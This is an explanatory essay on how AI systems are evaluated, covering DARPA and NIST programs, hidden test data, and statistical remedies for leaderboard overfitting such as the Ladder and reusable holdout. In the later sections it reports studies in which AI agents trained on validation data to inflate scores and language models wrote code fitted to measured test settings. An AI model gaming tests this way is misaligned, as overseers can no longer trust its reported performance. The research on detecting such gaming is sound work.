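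This looks like a large improvement on 2021, but the comparison is rough because the types of novelty had changed. The evaluators had also been releasing novelties after using them, so the developers may have learned what sorts of novelty the Monopoly team tended to invent. Differences of a few points between categories also mean little, because the agent's win rate ranged from 79% to 98% across categories even in the opening games of each series, before any change, when the rules were the same in every category.

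### Did it matter that outsiders invented the changes?

The best evidence that it did comes from another of the program's domains, a version of Minecraft in which an agent had to gather materials and make a pogo stick. Outside evaluators who knew nothing about one agent's design devised 180 scenarios for it. Its developers expected it to detect every change, but it missed about a third of those that altered a property of an existing object, such as the material of the walls around the game world. The developers had never given the agent any expectations about walls, so it had nothing to compare the new ones with, and they probably would not have thought to test for that change themselves.

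That is a single case, and nobody seems to have tested the same agents on both their own developers' novelties and equally elaborate ones from outsiders, which would settle the matter. Holder and colleagues call the separation essential for building such agents. They know the program well but are hardly neutral, since Senator managed it and Bryan Loyall, another co-author, led work on one of the agents. They also concede that hiding the novelties and the methods for generating them makes it difficult for peer reviewers to verify the results.

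The argument also doesn't require a separate contract. The evaluators caught the problem with the walls because they had not designed the agent. A colleague from another project or a rival agent team could have caught it too. DARPA expected the agent teams to write novelty generators for practice and encouraged them to share these with each other, which would have provided some of the same benefit for less money. But a colleague may hear about the agent's design informally, and a rival may choose problems that suit its own agent. An evaluator with no agent of its own avoids both difficulties.

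Outsiders have blind spots too. One team wrote the whole Monopoly library, so an agent could do well on it by being good at what that team had thought of. SAIL-ON's requirement to test each agent in several domains was probably as important as the firewall, because the tests then drew on the ideas of several inventors instead of one.

### How other DARPA programs divide the work

Developmental psychologists designed some of the tests for Machine Common Sense, a program DARPA started in 2019. They based the tests on experiments showing that infants look longer at a scene that violates their expectations, such as one where an object passes behind a screen and fails to come out. Computer scientists built systems that were supposed to have similar expectations. The original experiments had been published, so developers could study the kind of test even though they had not seen the particular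 scenes. For separate work on everyday knowledge expressed in language, DARPA used question sets from the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit.

GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception) funded defenses against inputs designed to fool an AI system, such as a sticker that makes a classifier misread a road sign. A defense is not worth much if it fails once an attacker understands it, so an evaluator has to study the defense and design an attack specifically for it. The evaluators in SAIL-ON's Monopoly tests were not supposed to know how the agents worked, but such ignorance would have made GARD's tests too easy. Two Six Technologies, IBM, MITRE and other organizations built the shared tools for GARD's tests and released them to the public.

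Two newer programs move further from the pattern of one team building a system and another testing it. AIQ (Artificial Intelligence Quantified) seeks mathematical guarantees of what an AI system can do, and separates deriving the guarantees from checking them against real systems. SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) funds the testers themselves. It aims to build a model red team, a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses, for AI that the military already uses or plans to use. Since the team's job is to break other people's systems, it has little reason to test them leniently.

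### The desert races

In a prize challenge, DARPA sets a problem, lets outside teams enter and pays whoever solves it best. Many entrants work at their own expense, and they have no influence over what the problem is. Holding the event in public makes the result hard to dispute.

The best-known example is the Grand Challenge for driverless vehicles. In March 2004, fifteen vehicles set out on a 142-mile course through the Mojave Desert for a prize of $1 million. DARPA gave the teams the route, as a list of coordinates, two hours before the start. The most successful vehicle, from Carnegie Mellon University, got a little over seven miles. DARPA repeated the race in October 2005 on a different 132-mile course, again with two hours' notice. Five vehicles finished, four of them within the ten-hour limit. Stanford University's vehicle won the $2 million prize with a time of just under seven hours.

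Withholding the route prevented a team from driving it in advance and storing every turn. But everyone knew the race would be in that desert. Carnegie Mellon's team collected detailed maps of the region beforehand, and when the route arrived, a room full of people spent the two hours planning a path and a speed for each stretch. The rules allowed this, and the vehicle still had to avoid obstacles by itself, but people did part of the task that spectators might have credited to the machine.

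The races also show the limits of a single invented problem. The course had no traffic, so a vehicle could win without being able to handle it. DARPA held another race in 2007, the Urban Challenge, in which vehicles had to obey traffic rules and share the road with other cars.

### Software with planted flaws

The 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge applied the method to computer security. Seven machines competed in Las Vegas without human help. Each received programs that were new to it and had to find the security flaws, repair its own copies and demonstrate attacks on its rivals' copies. The company ForAllSecure won the $2 million first prize with its machine, Mayhem.

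The organizers had programs with flaws written specially for the contest, and ran them on a simplified operating system that DARPA had also created for it. No entrant could have seen the programs before, so contamination was close to impossible. But the test was less realistic, because ordinary software is larger and messier and runs on operating systems with hundreds of functions, while the contest's had seven. A machine might have succeeded on these programs because they were simple.

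DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025, used real software instead. The organizers planted flaws in widely used open-source programs, and the entrants built automated systems to find and repair the flaws. According to DARPA's figures for the final, the seven systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and repaired 43 (68%). They also found 18 flaws that the organizers had not planted and supplied repairs for 11. A team from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two South Korean universities won the first prize of $4 million.

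The 18 discoveries of real flaws show that the systems had some ability to find flaws in real software, not just those the organizers had planted. A system might spot a planted flaw by recognizing something artificial about it, such as the organizers' habits in writing flaws, or, in principle, by comparing the contest's copy of a program with the public original. Neither method would find an unintentional flaw that was already in the original. The organizers did not need to know about the real flaws beforehand, because an entrant could prove that a flaw existed by submitting an input that triggered it.

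The discoveries don't show whether 86% is a fair estimate of the share of real flaws the systems would catch, because nobody knows how many real flaws the programs contained. If there were 20, the systems found 90% of them, which would suggest that the planted flaws were about as hard to find as real ones. If there were 200, the systems found 9%, and the planted flaws were much too easy. The organizers could get a better estimate by waiting a few years, counting the flaws that other people find in the same versions of the programs, and checking how many of those the contest systems had missed.

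## The case that hidden test data matter more than who runs the test

In the DARPA and NIST programs described so far, an outsider ran the test and the developers could not see it in advance. Statistical theory suggests that the scores were reliable mainly because the test was hidden. A fresh set of test items gives a reliable score the first few times it is used, whoever runs the test. If an independent evaluator keeps reporting scores on the same items, developers will eventually learn enough from the scores to overfit to those items.

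The ARC Prize, a contest in which AI systems solve abstract puzzles, ran this risk. Its organizers kept 100 puzzles private, but entrants could have overfitted to them without seeing them, because by 2024 the organizers had reported about 10,000 scores on those puzzles. The organizers acknowledged that this might have happened, according to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026).

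### How far a score can stray from the truth

Suppose an evaluator draws n test items at random from all the items a system might face. A system's score on them will differ somewhat from its true accuracy, the share it would get right if the supply of items were endless. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, puts the probability of a difference larger than ε at no more than 2exp(−2ε²n). If the evaluator scores k systems, the probability that at least one score is off by more than ε is at most k times that. Setting this equal to a small probability δ and solving for ε gives

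ε = √(ln(2k/δ) / (2n)).

All k scores are then within ε of the truth with probability at least 1 − δ. This is the usual justification for a hidden test set, and *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) starts from it.

With 1,000 items and δ = 0.05, the margin for a single system is √(ln 40 / 2,000) = 0.043, or 4.3 percentage points. For 1,000 systems it is √(ln 40,000 / 2,000) = 0.073, or 7.3 points. The margin grows by only about 70 percent because k, the number of systems, appears only inside a logarithm.

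The formula has no term for who the evaluator is, so the guarantee is the same whether a company or a government laboratory runs the test. But it holds only if developers finish all k systems before they learn any of the scores.

### How to score 60% by guessing

Blum and Hardt show how badly the guarantee can fail when developers use earlier scores to build later systems. Imagine a test of 1,000 yes/no items whose correct answers the evaluator chose by flipping a coin. Every system has a true accuracy of 50% on such items. A developer who never sees them can still reach a score of about 60% with 100 submissions and a final vote:

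1. The developer submits 100 lists of random answers. Each list gets 500 items right on average, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × ¼) = 15.8 items, or 1.58 percentage points.
2. Whenever a list scores below 50%, the developer reverses every answer on it, so that a score of 48.7% becomes 51.3%. Every list now scores at least 50%. The average distance of a normal variable from its mean is √(2/π) ≈ 0.80 standard deviations, so the lists average 50 + 0.80 × 1.58 = 51.26%. Each list therefore has a 51.26% chance of being right on any given item.
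3. For each item, the developer takes the answer that most of the lists give. The number of correct votes averages 51.26 out of 100, with a standard deviation of √(100 × ¼) = 5. The majority is right when more than 50 votes are correct. That threshold is 1.26/5 = 0.25 standard deviations below the average, and a normal variable lands above such a point 60% of the time.

(Blum and Hardt's attack discards the low-scoring lists instead of reversing them, which would give about 57% here.)

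On new items the vote is right half the time, because the scores contained no information about them. If the developer had fixed 101 systems in advance, the formula would have given a margin of 6.4 points, but the vote's test score is off by 10. That score's advantage over chance is roughly √(k/n)/π, so it grows with the square root of the number of submissions, not its logarithm.

| Random lists submitted | Margin for systems fixed in advance (points) | Expected score of the vote (%) |
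|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.5 | 53 |
| 100 | 6.4 | 60 |
| 1,000 | 7.3 | 79 |

An evaluator could keep the items in a vault and this would still work, because the information gets out through the scores.

The attack is weaker on tests with more possible answers, since a random guess then reveals less. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, 2019) gives an attack whose gain shrinks in proportion to the number of possible answers. The attack is also a worst case, since few developers submit random answers. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* found little evidence of substantial overfitting on the machine-learning competition website Kaggle. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) found no sign of adaptive overfitting in the examples it gives from an IARPA program.

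### Fewer scores, or vaguer ones

The simplest remedy is to limit submissions. NIST lets a developer submit a face recognition algorithm once every four months. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) explain in *Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* that the limit is meant to slow the rate at which developers can tune to the test data and to save computing time. At that pace, the 100 submissions in the example would take 33 years. NIST has kept the limit since renaming the program. The limit also delays honest developers, because a team that fixes a bug the day after submitting must wait four months for an official score.

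Evaluators can also round the scores, but this offers limited protection. Blum and Hardt, who studied Kaggle when it reported scores to five decimal places, proved that the attack still works if scores are accurate only to about 1/√n, where n is the number of test items. Five decimals would therefore offer protection only on a test with more than ten billion items. Even rounding to whole percentage points would not help in the example above. The developer could discard the lists that came back as exactly 50%, which carry the least information, and the vote would score about 61%. Rounding to the nearest five points would still allow about 58%, and it would prevent an honest developer from seeing a three-point improvement.

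### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, reports a new score only when a submission beats the developer's previous best by a set margin. Suppose the margin is one point and the best score so far is 80. If the next submission scores 80.6 or 45, the Ladder still reports 80. If it scores 82.3, the Ladder reports 82, which becomes the score to beat.

This works because the developer learns so little. With a one-point margin, the reported score can rise at most about 100 times, however many systems the developer submits. The full history of feedback is therefore a short list of which submissions raised the score and to what value. Blum and Hardt count the possible histories. Each history leads the developer to build a particular next system, so the number of histories limits the number of systems the developer could ever submit. The collection of possible systems does not depend on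 the test items, so the original formula applies again, with k as the size of the collection.

Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, work through a stricter version that tells developers only whether a submission improved on their best. It allows 50 submissions and stops at the seventh improvement. The first submission always counts as an improvement, so the other six can fall anywhere among the remaining 49, which gives about 14 million possible histories. On a test of 5,000 items, the margin of error is 2.4 points at the first improvement and 4.7 at the seventh. Allowing for 14 million possible systems adds only 2.3 points because the margin again depends on the logarithm of that number.

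Blum and Hardt ran their attack against a version of the Ladder that sets its own margin, using a simulated test of 4,000 items. The scores stayed within the range expected from chance. Among 100 random lists, only about five set a new record on average, so the attacker has few lists to combine by vote. They also used the Ladder to rescore 1,785 submissions to a Kaggle contest on predicting photo quality. The rankings barely changed, and the differences in the top ten were not statistically significant. That contest already had little overfitting, so the result shows only that the Ladder does little harm.

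Developers do lose information, since they can't tell a narrow failure from a large one, but this may matter less than it seems. Bertran and colleagues had AI agents design and train models for eight machine-learning tasks. Agents told only "improved" or "not improved" did at least as well on fresh data as agents given numerical scores.

The Ladder's guarantee also requires more data than testing systems fixed in advance. Halving its worst-case error takes eight times as many items, rather than four, because the error shrinks with the cube root of the number of items. A randomized version in *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) reduces this to a little under six times.

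A more serious limitation is that the Ladder assumes a single overall score, but developers usually want to know which tasks their system failed. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) attacked four language-model benchmarks that each combine several tasks. They took two existing models and submitted thousands of "routers", which sent each question to one model or the other at random. They then combined the promising routers by majority vote, much as in the coin-flip example.

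When the evaluator reported only new records in the overall score, the final router ranked first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones in 49% of trials. The rate rose to 95% when the evaluator also reported task-by-task scores for any router that no earlier submission had clearly beaten. On one benchmark, requiring an improvement of more than half a point cut the rate to 8% with overall scores, but only to 67% with task scores. The attacks needed between 2,048 and 32,768 submissions, far more than any DARPA performer makes, and Allouah and Duchi do not establish how often the problem arises in ordinary development. Still, an evaluator who adds a detailed breakdown to help developers reveals more about the test.

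### The reusable holdout

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proposed an algorithm that lets developers check results against a holdout set many times. It compares a system's accuracy on the training set with its accuracy on the holdout set. If the two are close, the algorithm returns the training figure, and the developer learns only that this figure was about right. If they are far apart, it returns the holdout figure with random noise added. After doing this a fixed number of times, it stops answering.

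Suppose a detector is correct on 85% of the training photographs. If it is correct on 84% of the holdout photographs, the developer receives the training score of 85%. If it is correct on only 70% of them, the answer might be 70.4%, and the developer has used up one of the permitted mistakes. Developers who rarely overfit can therefore ask a huge number of questions.

Dwork and colleagues tested the algorithm on data in which the attributes had no relation to the labels. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 attributes and a yes/no label, all random. A simulated analyst kept 500 attributes that seemed to predict the label in both sets and combined them into a classifier. The classifier scored over 63% on the ordinary holdout set, although its true accuracy was 50%. When the analyst could consult the holdout set only through the algorithm, the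 reported accuracy was correct to within the four-point tolerance they had chosen. In another run, 20 of the attributes did carry some information about the label, and the analyst still found a good classifier.

The main drawback is again the amount of data needed. The number of holdout items required grows roughly with the square root of the budget, so allowing 100 mistakes takes about ten times as many items as testing systems fixed in advance. The experiment used looser settings than the proof requires, so the guarantee does not strictly cover it. Systems that get nearly every training item right also pose a practical problem, because each question would show a large gap between the training and holdout scores and use up the budget. The theory allows the evaluator to compare the holdout score with one from a separate practice set instead.

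### A final set scored once

Keeping a separate holdout set and scoring it once, at the end, is the simplest and most reliable remedy. Kaggle does this with most of its hidden data. In the photo-quality contest, 3,600 items produced the scores that entrants saw during the competition, and the other 8,400 decided the final ranking. If four finalists each take a fresh 1,000-item test once, the formula puts all four scores within 5.0 points of their true values with 95% confidence, no matter how many earlier submissions they made on other items.

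Hidden test items can't help anyone during development. They are no longer fresh once the evaluator publishes the scores, so the next round needs a new set. Making one is cheap when the items are photographs, but expensive when experts have to write each answer.

*Gaming Without an Attacker* (Gallego, 2026) shows how useful a final check can be and how much it depends on secrecy. Three language models repeatedly rewrote small programs for graphics chips to make them faster, and a new version was kept only if it beat the previous one on a few measured settings. Gallego then scored the final versions once on a hidden setting that had been left out of the measurements. Of 53 programs that had become at least 5% faster on the measured settings, 16 were less than 5% faster on the hidden setting or gave wrong answers there. Two of the 16 had reached the limits of the hardware. Most of the rest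 contained code fitted to the measured settings, such as a fast route for exactly the sizes in the test, though nobody had asked the models for this.

For three tasks, the instructions had accidentally revealed the hidden setting, and some models wrote special code for it. Gallego reran those tasks with and without the disclosure and changed nothing else. The special code appeared in four cases with the disclosure and in none of those four without it. In one of them, the program ran 2.31 times as fast as the original on the final check with the disclosure and 0.68 times as fast without it. The overall share of programs that passed hardly changed, and three tasks is a small sample. But the same researcher ran the same test both times, so the difference must have come from hiding the setting or from chance.

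### Someone has to enforce the limits

People who favor independent evaluators can accept all of this mathematics. They reply that every remedy is a rule, and that developers are badly placed to enforce rules on themselves.

Even counting a team's submissions requires checking who is submitting, because a team that can open ten accounts gets ten separate Ladders. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of test items needed for the same accuracy rises in proportion to the number of accounts. NIST therefore requires a signed agreement, an email address from the developer's organization and a substantial website before it will test a face recognition algorithm. Grother and colleagues explain that NIST also forbids submitted software to contact any server, since it could use the connection to smuggle out the test images. If NIST catches an algorithm trying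 to contact one, it stops all of the organization's tests and deletes the organization's reports, penalties that a company seems unlikely to impose on itself.

The guarantees above assume that a developer learns about the test items only through scores, but a developer who holds the data can also look at them directly. In their main experiments, Bertran and colleagues kept the validation data (called test data here) out of the agents' reach and found no overfitting on any of the eight tasks. They then gave agents the data and told them to maximize the validation score by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on fresh data, often because the agents had trained on the validation items. The researchers also changed the instructions and, for several tasks, made the data more tempting to memorize, so the experiment doesn't show how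 often a developer with access and ordinary motives would overfit. But a limit on submissions would not have stopped these agents, because they could overfit without submitting anything.

Outsiders also can't check how many versions a company scored. A company that scores 20 versions and reports the best publishes the same kind of number as one that scores its system once. The formula can account for the 20 versions if readers know about them, but readers know only what the company tells them.

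*Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), from the U.S. Food and Drug Administration (FDA), is guidance for makers of software that helps doctors find abnormalities in radiology images. According to a summary by the DiMe Society, a digital-medicine organization, the FDA expects safeguards such as firewalls and audit trails when a test dataset is reused. An audit trail records who has used the test data, so outsiders can inspect that record without having to run the test themselves.

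### Which roles need to be independent

The statistical argument clearly requires only one of the five roles in a test, holding the data, to be independent of the developers. That role has to include deciding how many scores to release and in how much detail, because a custodian who guards the items but answers every query will not prevent adaptive overfitting. The custodian could work for the same company as the developers, as long as the developers really cannot access the data.

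Developers can run their own systems if the evaluator withholds only the answers, as Kaggle does, but a custodian who keeps the test items hidden has to run the systems too. Scoring requires the answers, so whoever holds them has to do it, but where a program can compare the systems' output with the answers automatically, it doesn't matter who starts the program.

Developers can propose the metric and the kinds of forged photograph to include without weakening the guarantee, but they can't pick the photographs themselves, because they would then have seen the test. The formula also doesn't show whether those were the right kinds to include. The margin of error is the same whoever pays the custodian, though a custodian who needs the developer's goodwill may find it hard to refuse one more submission.

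## The case against strict separation: narrow measures, lost expertise and tests nobody can inspect

The statistical argument requires only that somebody other than the developers guard the test data. Many programs separate developers from evaluators much more strictly than that, and critics think the added strictness does harm. They complain that outside evaluators choose tasks that are easy to score and ignore what developers know about their own systems. If the evaluators also keep the test secret, nobody else can find their mistakes.

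### Measuring what is easy to score

An evaluator who has to rank fifteen rival teams needs a score that the losers will accept, such as the number of wrong words in a transcript. It is much harder to settle whether the transcript helped somebody do a job, because the answer depends on the person and the job. The evaluator therefore has a good reason to prefer the error count, and teams whose funding depends on it have an incentive to lower it whether or not anyone benefits.

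Sparck Jones argued in 2001 that the DARPA and NIST language evaluations had left out both the people who use a system and the setting in which they use it. Her advice was "Don't look at the system, look at its role."

In her example from document search, someone wants documents on modern laser printing. The fifth result contains a useful paragraph, and the tenth contains nearly the same one. TREC assessors judged each document separately as relevant or not, so a system got credit for both, even though a person who had read the fifth would learn almost nothing from the tenth. TREC's usual measure also averaged precision over the top 1,000 results, far more than most people would look at.

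She found similar gaps in speech recognition. Word error rate counts every word equally, but software that searches recordings usually discards word order and small words such as "of", so those errors do no harm. In a conversation about flights, a system that catches only part of a request can ask a question it would have needed to ask anyway. In one of her examples, the imperfect system has the same information as a perfect one after the same number of turns.

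She was hardest on the Message Understanding Conferences, whose tests she called "very artificial and very strange." For example, a news report might say that Ruritanian nationalists kidnapped the Grandian ambassador, citing Grandia's misdeeds. A system filling in the reason for the attack could answer that the victim was Grandian, that he was a prominent Grandian, or that he officially represented Grandia. The right answer depends on how the database will be used, which the organizers had not specified. Systems got credit for matching whatever the people writing the answer key had chosen.

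Sparck Jones feared a "vicious evaluation circle", in which researchers focus more and more narrowly on the part of a task that the tests cover. Search precision had already levelled off at 30–40% in ordinary conditions, and even queries that experts had carefully built by hand reached only about 50%. Researchers were pursuing small percentage gains in average precision and paying little attention to what people did with the results.

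Much of this criticism also applies to tests that developers run themselves. Sparck Jones noted that DARPA's translation tests were not radically different from other tests that ignored context. IBM's speech group, which graded its own work, also relied on a fixed automatic metric. Returning evaluation to developers would not by itself involve users in it.

Outside evaluators can also test how useful a system is, as NIST did with the TRANSTAC translation devices. DARPA's evaluation of automatic summaries tested whether they helped people judge a document's relevance, sort documents and answer questions. Sparck Jones credited DARPA for this, although she thought the first two tasks demanded little of a summary.

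Cost is probably a bigger obstacle to testing with live users than separation is. Suppose an evaluator wants to test ten systems on 50 search requests. Once assessors have judged the documents, a program can score all ten systems, and an eleventh next year, at almost no extra cost. But live users who repeat a search remember what they found the first time, so the evaluator needs a new session for each request on each system. That means 500 sessions for the ten systems and another 50 for the eleventh. People also differ in how well they search, so a reliable comparison would need several times as many.

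Sparck Jones supported the controlled tests for the early development of a technology and thought they had greatly improved speech recognition. She wanted evaluators to bring in real users once the basic technology was respectable, and she thought search and speech had already reached that point. An independent evaluator could follow that advice but would have to give up some comparability, as the Message Understanding Conferences did each time they changed their task.

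### Losing what the builders know

The people who built a system usually know where it is weak, because they remember which data they lacked and which problems they patched in a hurry. Evaluators who cannot talk to them have to rediscover these weaknesses and may miss some. Developers also now update AI systems often, so an annual evaluation may describe a version that nobody uses any more.

The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the U.S. Air Force, supports part of this complaint. The committee looked at the Air Force's prototypes and concluded that early user involvement and continual testing were essential to success.

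One of its examples is software that draws radar-like weather maps for places without radar, using lightning data, satellite images and weather models. MIT Lincoln Laboratory adapted it from earlier work for the Federal Aviation Administration, and had to tune and retrain it for different parts of the world. When a company took over the software, it checked its own copy against a running version that the laboratory let it use. Experts in machine learning and weather forecasting took part from the start and stayed on after the system went into use. A single outside test might have shown that the maps were poor in some region, but it would not have shown that retraining on local data could fix them.

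But the same study describes a program that tested continually without relying on developers' claims. Project Maven, which the Department of Defense set up in 2017, first used AI to find and track objects in drone video. It bought algorithms from commercial vendors and trained them on military data. Vendors supplied their own test results, but Maven retested every algorithm and trained model on data the vendors had not seen. It also tested each update, testing more when the model had changed more. Later versions usually needed less testing.

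Maven's experience also shows that independence is not enough. Its first staff had never tested AI and had to depend on the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, military research laboratories and several companies. The soldiers and analysts who would use the models did not know how to interpret the technical scores, so Maven's staff had to explain them. Nobody had set formal performance requirements, and Maven and the users mostly just agreed that a model had done well enough under operational conditions. Precise scores on hidden data were useful for that discussion, but they could not determine how well a model needed to perform.

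A developer who knows that a forgery detector fails on erased objects can tell the evaluator to test for them, or can design a test that leaves them out. A program can encourage the first and prevent the second by letting developers propose tests while somebody else decides which to use. SAIL-ON, for instance, contractually required its developers and test inventors to share information. Such arrangements take time, but they recover much of the expertise that strict separation loses.

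### The explainable AI program's abandoned test

DARPA's explainable AI program (XAI), which ran from 2017 to 2021, let developers do an unusually large part of the evaluation. It funded systems that could explain their outputs to the people relying on them, such as an intelligence analyst who might want to know why a system recommended investigating a particular activity. Eleven teams built the systems, another studied the psychology of explanation, and the Naval Research Laboratory was the evaluator.

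DARPA originally planned a fairly conventional division of roles. Developers would spend 18 months demonstrating their systems on problems of their own, then 30 months comparing them on common problems set by the government evaluator. Each team would tackle one of two common problems, either in data analysis or in autonomous systems.

The program dropped the common problems. Its managers and lead evaluator later wrote that it soon became clear that exploring many approaches in many domains would be more valuable. They also concluded that different people need different explanations. A doctor, for example, explains a diagnosis differently to a colleague than to a patient. Two common problems could therefore have covered only a little of what the program wanted to learn.

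The teams instead designed and ran their own experiments with people using their systems. The Naval Research Laboratory developed a way to score the design of these experiments, covering the choice of task and participants, the hypothesis, the explanations and how they were presented, and how data were collected and analyzed. The evaluator, which was originally supposed to test the developers' systems, now graded the developers' experiments.

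The new plan added human users, whose absence from earlier DARPA evaluations Sparck Jones had noted. About 12,700 people took part. Researchers guided about 1,900 of them through the experiments, and the rest worked on their own, many online. The teams that did best combined computer scientists with experts in psychology or human-computer interaction. The program also produced some evidence that training a system to explain itself can make it more accurate, although DARPA had expected a trade-off between explainability and accuracy.

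In exchange, DARPA gave up the ability to compare teams. Suppose one team finds that heat maps make its users 12 percentage points better at spotting misidentified birds, and another finds that written explanations make its users 8 points better at predicting a robot's route. Nobody can tell from these results which kind of explanation is better, because the bird task may have been easier.

Grading an experiment's design is also weaker protection than running the experiment. A good design score should rule out a badly chosen control group or a careless analysis, but a team could still run an excellent experiment on the one problem that suited its technique. The program's managers concluded that no universal solution to explaining AI exists. They may well be right, but eleven teams working on different problems would have had trouble finding one even if it existed.

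DARPA might have kept some of the comparison with little extra work. If each team had also tested its technique on one other team's problem, the program would have needed eleven more experiments, and each technique would have been tried on at least one problem that its developers had not chosen. Some pairings would have been impossible, since a method for explaining images may not apply to a robot. Still, the managers could have had the variety they wanted without giving up every common problem.

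### Mistakes in a secret test

When an evaluator keeps a test secret, nobody outside can correct its errors. Suppose the evaluator of the photograph program labels a genuine picture as a forgery. Every detector that classifies the picture correctly loses a point, and no developer can report the mistake because none has seen the picture. If the test were public, a developer would probably report it within weeks.

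NIST made errors of this kind in its own face recognition tests. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2021), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2*, report that in March 2020 NIST corrected its results for frontal police mugshots after removing images that should not have been in the test. Most were side views, tattoos of faces, faces on T-shirts, and photographs hanging on the wall behind the intended person. Every algorithm's miss rate fell. The correction also changed a substantive finding. Algorithms now did better with a database of one recent photograph per person than with one containing several photographs from each person's life.

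Such mistakes matter more as algorithms improve. If an algorithm fails on 1 test in 100, and the evaluator has mislabeled 1 in 2,000, then mislabeling explains at most a twentieth of the failures. If the algorithm fails on only 1 in 1,000, mislabeling could explain up to half. At a NIST conference, the face recognition company ROC (2024) said it was unclear what errors remained in NIST's nearly solved tests. It suggested that NIST analyze those errors and share its findings with vendors.

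Secrecy can hide favoritism too. Truong, Wang and colleagues discuss the example of Scale AI in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* The company prepares training data for AI developers and also ranks their models on private tests. Those tests may resemble the data it has sold to some developers, which would give those developers an advantage even if nobody intended it. Outsiders cannot check this because they can't see the tests or the data.

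### Private questions, public design

Truong and colleagues propose that evaluators keep a benchmark's content private, to prevent contamination and gaming, and publish its design. The content is the questions, the answer key, the rule for deciding whether an answer is right, and the method of combining results into a total. The design is the ability that the benchmark should measure and the evidence that it measures it.

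Their model is the SAT, the American college entrance examination. The College Board keeps current questions secret but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades. Specialists also monitor how individual questions perform. The equivalent for the photograph program would be to keep the photographs secret but publish the kinds of forgery in the test, why they were chosen, and evidence that detectors with high scores also do well on real cases.

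The argument for hiding the content draws on economic models of strategic opacity, in which whoever sets a reward conceals part of how it works. Truong and colleagues cite a 2018 model by Florian Ederer, Richard Holden and Margaret Meyer, in which a worker does not know how much each part of the job will count.

Suppose a developer has ten months to improve a forgery detector. Each month spent on pasted faces or erased objects raises the detector's score on that kind of forgery by one point. If the evaluator announces that pasted faces count for 80% of the total score and erased objects for 20%, the developer will spend all ten months on faces, because that raises the total by 0.8 × 10 = 8 points, while splitting the time equally would raise it by only 5.

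Suppose the evaluator says that a coin toss will decide which kind of forgery counts for 80%. Ten months on faces will gain either 8 points or 2, an average of 5, while five months on each kind will gain 5 however the coin lands. A developer who dislikes risk will split the time and produce a more general detector. Announcing equal weights might not work, because a developer who found faces slightly easier would still spend all ten months on them. Ederer and colleagues proved that randomizing can beat the best open scheme when workers dislike risk and know more than the evaluator about which task suits them.

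Other models support other kinds of secrecy. In one by Mark Braverman and Sumegha Garg, people can pay to change their characteristics so that an automated classifier treats them better. The classifier must be partly random to strike the best balance between accuracy and the cost of those changes. An evaluator can add this randomness by drawing new hidden questions for each submission. Douglas Bernheim and Michael Whinston showed that when a contract cannot cover everything that matters, it is often better to leave out some things it could cover. For example, a safety evaluator might announce that it will grade models but not commit in advance to the score needed for an A.

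Hiding a test's rules can also backfire. In one model that Truong and colleagues discuss, hiding a classifier's rule makes the classifier less accurate, particularly when the evaluator does not know what people believe the rule to be. If developers wrongly think a test contains only pasted faces, they will neglect erased objects, and the evaluator may conclude that erased objects are inherently hard to detect. In another model, groups pool their results to work out the hidden rule, which gives members of better-informed groups an advantage. A secret test could likewise favor companies that share information with each other.

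These models mostly explain why an evaluator might hide a test from developers who would game it. They do not cover evaluators' mistakes, which were the original complaint. Publishing a test's design helps outsiders spot a badly chosen task, but it would not have revealed the tattoos and T-shirts in NIST's collection, because nobody had included them on purpose.

Somebody has to look at the test items to find such mistakes. If the twenty best algorithms all fail on the same photograph, the evaluator should inspect it. Outside reviewers could examine a sample after signing a confidentiality agreement. An evaluator can also publish retired questions, although NIST could hardly do this with people's mugshots and visa photographs.

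### NIST's face recognition tests

NIST's tests show how much an evaluator can disclose while keeping the test data secret. They cover two main tasks. Verification compares two photographs to decide whether they show the same person, as at a passport gate. Identification searches for one person's face in a database that may hold millions.

Companies send their software to NIST and never receive the test photographs. NIST's *FRTE Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) 2024* (2024) set out the steps for a recent test on video. The developer signs an agreement and adapts its software to a published interface, the set of commands that NIST's programs use to run it. The developer then checks the software with NIST's package, encrypts the software and sends NIST a download link. Participation is free and open to developers worldwide.

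The software arrives compiled, in a form that a computer can run but a person cannot easily read, so NIST doesn't learn how the algorithm works. The developer doesn't learn what is in the photographs. This is safer than the usual way of testing a commercial language model, in which the evaluator sends every question to the developer's computers. Truong and colleagues point out that the developer can record those questions, so a private benchmark may leak a little each time someone uses it.

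By 2021 the identification test used six collections of photographs, all of which NIST withheld from developers: frontal mugshots, side-view mugshots, webcam pictures, photographs from immigration applications, and pictures taken in airport immigration lanes and at kiosks for registered travelers. Grother and colleagues argue that withholding the photographs makes the test realistic as well as fair, because face recognition companies usually have no access to their customers' photographs either.

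NIST began continuous testing in 2017, with its limit of one submission every four months. It has sometimes given developers more than a score. In 2018, it ran the identification test in three rounds and gave them technical feedback between rounds. NIST now requires new participants to meet a minimum standard of accuracy in verification before they can enter the identification test (Singal, 2026, *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation*).

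NIST publishes the test procedures and each algorithm's results under its developer's name. The results pages also show speed, memory use, and how error rates vary with sex and region of birth. They give separate results for investigations, in which a person reviews a list of possible matches, and for automated uses such as boarding an aircraft, in which false alarms must be rare. This partly meets Sparck Jones's demand that evaluators consider how people will use a system.

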